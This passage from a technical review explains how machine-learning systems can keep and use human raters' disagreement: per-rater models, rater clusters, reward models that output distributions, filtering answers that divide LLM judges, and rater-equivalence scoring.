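A soft label doesn't record who gave which rating, so it can't show whether the people who disliked D also share other tastes. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) describe a design by Davani and colleagues that keeps this information. The model has one shared representation of the text and a separate output for each rater. The training loss for each item is the sum of the losses for the raters who labelled it. When Davani and colleagues combined the predicted ratings into one label, it was at least as accurate as the prediction of a model trained on majority votes, and their model's uncertainty correlated with disagreement among the raters.

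Another design uses a rater embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns for each rater and takes as input along with the text. Raters with similar tastes get similar lists, so the model can use one person's ratings to improve its predictions for another.

In a method called jury learning, the user chooses the make-up of a jury, the system selects simulated raters to match, and the output is their combined verdict. D would get a verdict of "useless" from a jury of people like raters 1 and 3, but "excellent" from people like raters 2 and 4.

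Predicting disagreement directly may work better for finding divisive items than predicting each rater's labels. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tested both approaches on arguments that four crowd workers had labelled with the values behind them, such as achievement or personal security. Some models predicted each worker's labels and flagged an argument when the predictions differed. Their average F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases and is 1 at best, was 0.25 to 0.36. Models that predicted directly whether the workers would disagree scored 0.65 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. The researchers used paraphrases to balance the training data only for the direct models, which may explain part of the gap.

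### Clusters of raters who agree

Many raters label too few items to model individually. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts described by Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, one of 11 annotators supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676. Belay and colleagues therefore group the raters first:

1. For each pair of raters, measure agreement on the items that both labelled.
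2. Group the raters into clusters, usually three, so that members of a cluster tend to agree.
3. Take the majority label within each cluster.
4. Train a model to predict every cluster's label, then take a majority vote of the predictions.

They applied the method to 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. The averages below cover 39 of the datasets. Macro-F1, given here out of 100, is the F1 score averaged over the possible labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

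| Task | Languages | Model trained on majority labels | Best cluster model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 12 | 42.7 | 55.1 |
| Emotion | 14 | 45.1 | 49.2 |
| Hate speech | 13 | 61.2 | 73.9 |

These gains are weaker evidence for clustering than they look, because only 15 of the datasets had enough raters to group. In the rest, each rater counted as a separate cluster. On the 15 datasets with grouped raters, models with a shared representation of the text averaged 64.1 with one output per cluster and 57.2 with one output per rater.

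Several of the majority-label models also seem to have failed to train. In Mozambican Portuguese, where 66% of the posts are neutral, the majority-label model scored 26.5, exactly what a model would score by calling every post neutral. The sentiment scores for Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba are also within 0.2 points of what a model would get by always giving the most common label, though another table in the paper gives a much higher score for Yoruba. In the other eight languages, the majority-label models averaged 52.6 for sentiment, compared with 48.3 for the cluster design that did best overall. Some cluster models appear to have failed in the same way, so the averages may reflect unstable training more than the value of clusters.

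In the last step of the method, Belay and colleagues also reduce the clusters to one label and compare it with the majority label. Their experiment therefore tests whether clusters help predict the majority label, not how well the model represents minorities.

### Reward models that output a distribution

Zhang and colleagues built two kinds of reward model that can represent a split. The first gives each answer a bell curve of possible rewards, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For two answers X and Y, the difference between their rewards then also follows a bell curve:

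mean = μX − μY

variance = σX² + σY² − 2ρσXσY

The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar answers similarly. In training, it is the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a factor tuned on separate data. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of raters who would give that judgement. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual shares, which has the same optimal solution as minimising cross-entropy.

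C and D both have a mean of 3, and their standard deviations are 0 and 2. (The earlier figure of 2.31 for D came from a formula that estimates the spread among all potential raters.) From these values, the model predicts that 20% of raters would call the pair a tie, 35% would have a slight preference and 45% a significant one. In fact, all four raters would have a significant preference, two for each answer, because every score for D is two points away from C's 3. The bell curve shows that opinions of D vary widely, but it peaks at 3, a score nobody gave D.

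The second kind of model predicts the share of each score from 1 to 5, so it can represent D's two groups exactly. Zhang and colleagues measure how divisive an answer is by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. The result is 0 for C and 0.25 for D, the highest possible value. It would also be 0 for an answer that half the raters scored 2 and the other half 4, so this measure detects only splits between 1 and 5.

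The table shows how often each model picked the answer people preferred, and its AUROC for spotting divisive pairs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
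| Mean and spread, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Share of each score | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The earlier method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, doesn't account for ties or for the difference between slight and significant preferences. In each dataset, the best new model's AUROC was about 0.16 higher than with Bradley-Terry training, and its accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points lower.

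Part of that gain comes from a weak comparison. The single-score models did worse than guessing because the test treated a small gap between two scores as a sign of a divisive pair, when divisive pairs tended to have slightly larger gaps. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a public reward model, had an AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref. Treating a large gap as the sign of a divisive pair would have given it 0.600, close to the new method's 0.615. This rule was chosen with hindsight, and Nemotron is a much bigger model, but the result shows that a single score can contain some information about disagreement.

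An AUROC of 0.648 is also modest in practice. In about 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators have significant preferences for opposite responses. If the model's scores for these divisive pairs and for the other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, flagging the highest-scoring 15% of pairs would catch only about 28% of the divisive ones, and nearly three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms.

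### Using a predicted split

How a chatbot should handle predicted disagreement depends on the cause. If the request is unclear, the chatbot can ask the user what they meant or answer several interpretations at once. When people differ about length, it can give a short answer with a longer one below it.

If users differ in taste, the chatbot can adapt to each of them by using a model that predicts ratings separately for each rater or cluster of raters. It could compare a user's past ratings with those of known raters, then show D to someone who usually agrees with raters 2 and 4, and C to someone who usually agrees with raters 1 and 3. A new user has no past ratings, so the chatbot would have to start with the average rating or ask what the user prefers.

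A developer can also give divisive answers less weight in training, or lower their reward. Subtracting half the standard deviation from the mean would leave C at 3 but reduce D to 2. This favours answers that few people dislike, though it may make a chatbot blander.

Predictions of disagreement are still unreliable, so they are best used where a false alarm does little harm. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest using them to decide which items need more annotations, or to prompt the moderator of a public debate to ask further questions. Zhang and colleagues recommend using them to find divisive prompts in chatbot benchmarks, which the benchmarks' creators can then examine and remove. False alarms would be much more annoying if the predictions decided when to ask users a question and three out of four questions were needless.

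### Dropping answers that divide the judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) go further and give disputed answers no weight. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical and scientific questions. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and two LLM judges scored each one against a list of criteria. Training made answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. When the judges' scores for an answer were too far apart, they replaced its reward with the average for the remaining answers, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

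On a five-point scale, the best threshold was a gap of 1.2 points for medicine and 1.6 for science. The filter removed about 5% of answers in medicine with one pair of judges, and 24% in science with another. The results below use the second pair, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, for both subjects.

| Training reward | Medicine (HealthBench) | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.339 | 0.406 |
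| Two judges, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| Two judges, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 | 0.412 |

In science, the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant. In medicine, the confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, which may be large. In a smaller medical test, dropping 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping only 2% lowered it to 0.273. Such a large drop is hard to explain when so few answers were removed.

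If one judge shared rater 1's taste and the other rater 2's, they would give D a 1 and a 5, and the method would drop D and keep C. This stops the chatbot from learning one side of a dispute, but it discards cases in which one side is right. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could remove an answer because one judge correctly noticed a safety problem that the other missed. The filter also does not correct biases that both judges share.

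LLM judges often disagree about the same items people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* measured disagreement among 13 language models on a scale from 0, when all agree, to 0.5, when they are evenly divided. In the studies with the more reliable human coders, disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where three people agreed and 0.250 on texts where they didn't. Filtering out items that judges disagree about would therefore probably remove a disproportionate number of items that divide people.

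### Testing against one rater at a time

Majority labels cause problems in testing as well as in training. Resnick and colleagues describe a classifier that answers "positive" for every item in a set where 60% of people would call each item positive. It agrees with a random person 60% of the time, but it matches the majority vote of a large panel almost every time.

It is misleading to compare a model's agreement with the majority to people's agreement with each other. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), 288 people chose the more persuasive of two arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person judged 10 of the 50 pairs. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, matched the majority on 72.0% of the pairs.

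The 16-point gap between the judge and a person doesn't show that the judge is better, because the two figures use different standards. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair, 56% agreement between two people implies a split of about 67 to 33. The other values in the table follow from the same assumption.

| | Matches the majority | Matches a random person |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 67% | 56% |
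| LLM judge | 72% | 58% |
| Majority vote of three people | 75% | 59% |

By either standard, the judge is slightly better than one person and slightly worse than three. With only 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its 72% result runs from about 58% to 83%, so even its lead over one person is uncertain.

Bamberger and colleagues also compared the judge with each participant, scoring both against the remaining participants. The judge did at least as well as the participant 84.1% of the time. This comparison is fairer, but it counts ties in the judge's favour. With the same 67–33 split, a randomly chosen person in the judge's place would score about 78%, and a coin toss about 66%.

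For subjective questions, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the results. The best possible score is then well below 100%. In the persuasion example, it would be about 67%, which a model would get by always choosing the majority's answer. When a question has a correct answer that someone can eventually check, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, they recommend using that answer instead of raters' opinions.

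### Rater equivalence

A score of 58% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. Resnick and colleagues therefore convert a model's score into its rater equivalence, the number of people whose combined judgement would predict another person's answer equally well:

1. For each item, set aside one rater's label as the standard.
2. Draw k of the other raters and combine their labels into a prediction.
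3. Score the prediction against the standard, and average over all items and many random draws.
4. Repeat this for panels of one, two, three or more raters.
5. Score the model against the same standard, and find the panel size at which people do equally well.

The result can be a fraction. A model equivalent to 1.96 raters does as well as asking two people about 96% of the items and one person about the rest.

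| Predictor | What it predicts | Rater equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier by Jigsaw, a Google unit | Whether a person would call a Wikipedia comment a personal attack | 7.63 |
| Classifier for the CredBank news dataset | Whether a person would call a reported event certainly accurate | 0.48 |
| Vote totals on Reddit | Which of two images a person would prefer | 2.39 |

The CredBank classifier performed worse than a single rater. It did only as well as asking one person about 48% of the events and using the overall average for the rest. Vote totals on the Reddit images predicted a person's preference less well than a poll of three people, even though most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

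Resnick and colleagues estimate a panel's prediction of the next vote from other items with the same pattern of votes. If 90% of items with two positive votes and one negative vote got a positive vote next, the panel's prediction for such an item is 90%. If they used raw vote shares, a single positive vote would produce a near-certain prediction of another. This would make people appear to predict badly and raise the equivalence of the Reddit votes from 2.39 to 11.41.

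The rater equivalence method treats raters as interchangeable, so a model could have a high rater equivalence of seven overall while predicting a minority's answers poorly. Resnick and colleagues suggest calculating rater equivalence separately for each group.

### The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks

The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) competitions have moved away from majority labels in stages. The first, in 2021, introduced a common framework for testing models on data with disagreement. The second, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), scored predictions of both the soft label and the single aggregated label. The third, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), dropped the aggregated label and had participants predict either the soft label or individual annotators' labels. Fewer teams took part than in 2023.

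Two of the datasets in the third competition used rating scales, which are harder to score than categories. One of the competition's measures is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. Answer D's actual ratings were half 1s and half 5s. Suppose one model predicts that everyone would give it a 3, while another predicts half 2s and half 4s. Both have the maximum distance of 2, although the second prediction is closer to the actual ratings. The earth mover's distance, which accounts for the order of the points, would be 2 for the first model and 1 for the second.

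The separate task for individual annotators addresses a complaint from 2023. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* describes a model that predicted every annotator's labels but failed to beat a simpler model on the competition's metric. The paper argues that the metric rewarded predicting the overall level of disagreement and gave no credit for capturing individual views. The 2023 organisers left open whether modelling individual annotators is useful.

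### Objections to keeping disagreement

Models of individual raters need more data than most projects collect. In GoEmotions, a dataset of 54,263 English comments, the 82 raters each labelled between 3 and about 4,800 comments. Three labels are too few to learn a person's taste. Clusters and rater embeddings help by pooling information across raters, but they can assign someone tastes they don't have. A soft label is safer when most raters have contributed little.

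Another objection is that these methods preserve mistakes along with opinions. Unclear instructions can do more damage than careless rating because they affect many labels at once. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three people classified texts under one set of rules, then again after the researchers clarified the definitions and added guidance for mixed cases. Alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. A model trained on the first labels would have learned confusion about the rules as if it were a difference of opinion. The checks on raters and instructions therefore have to come before training.

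Many products also need a single decision, such as whether to remove a post. Predicting how people would split is still useful because the platform can choose a threshold for each purpose. It might hide a post from children if 20% of people would find it harmful, but remove it for everyone only at 70%. A majority label fixes the threshold at 50% for every purpose. When a written policy settles the question, though, the share of raters who misread the policy should not affect the outcome.

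Someone also has to decide whose views count. In the earlier example of a company whose raters mostly dislike answer D, a jury that matches the public would be evenly split, while one that matches the raters would reject D. Jury learning makes this choice explicit, but it can't determine which jury is right or represent people who are missing from the data. Using language models in their place is risky. Resnick and colleagues cite research in which models' portrayals of marginalised groups resembled outsiders' stereotypes more than the groups' own views.
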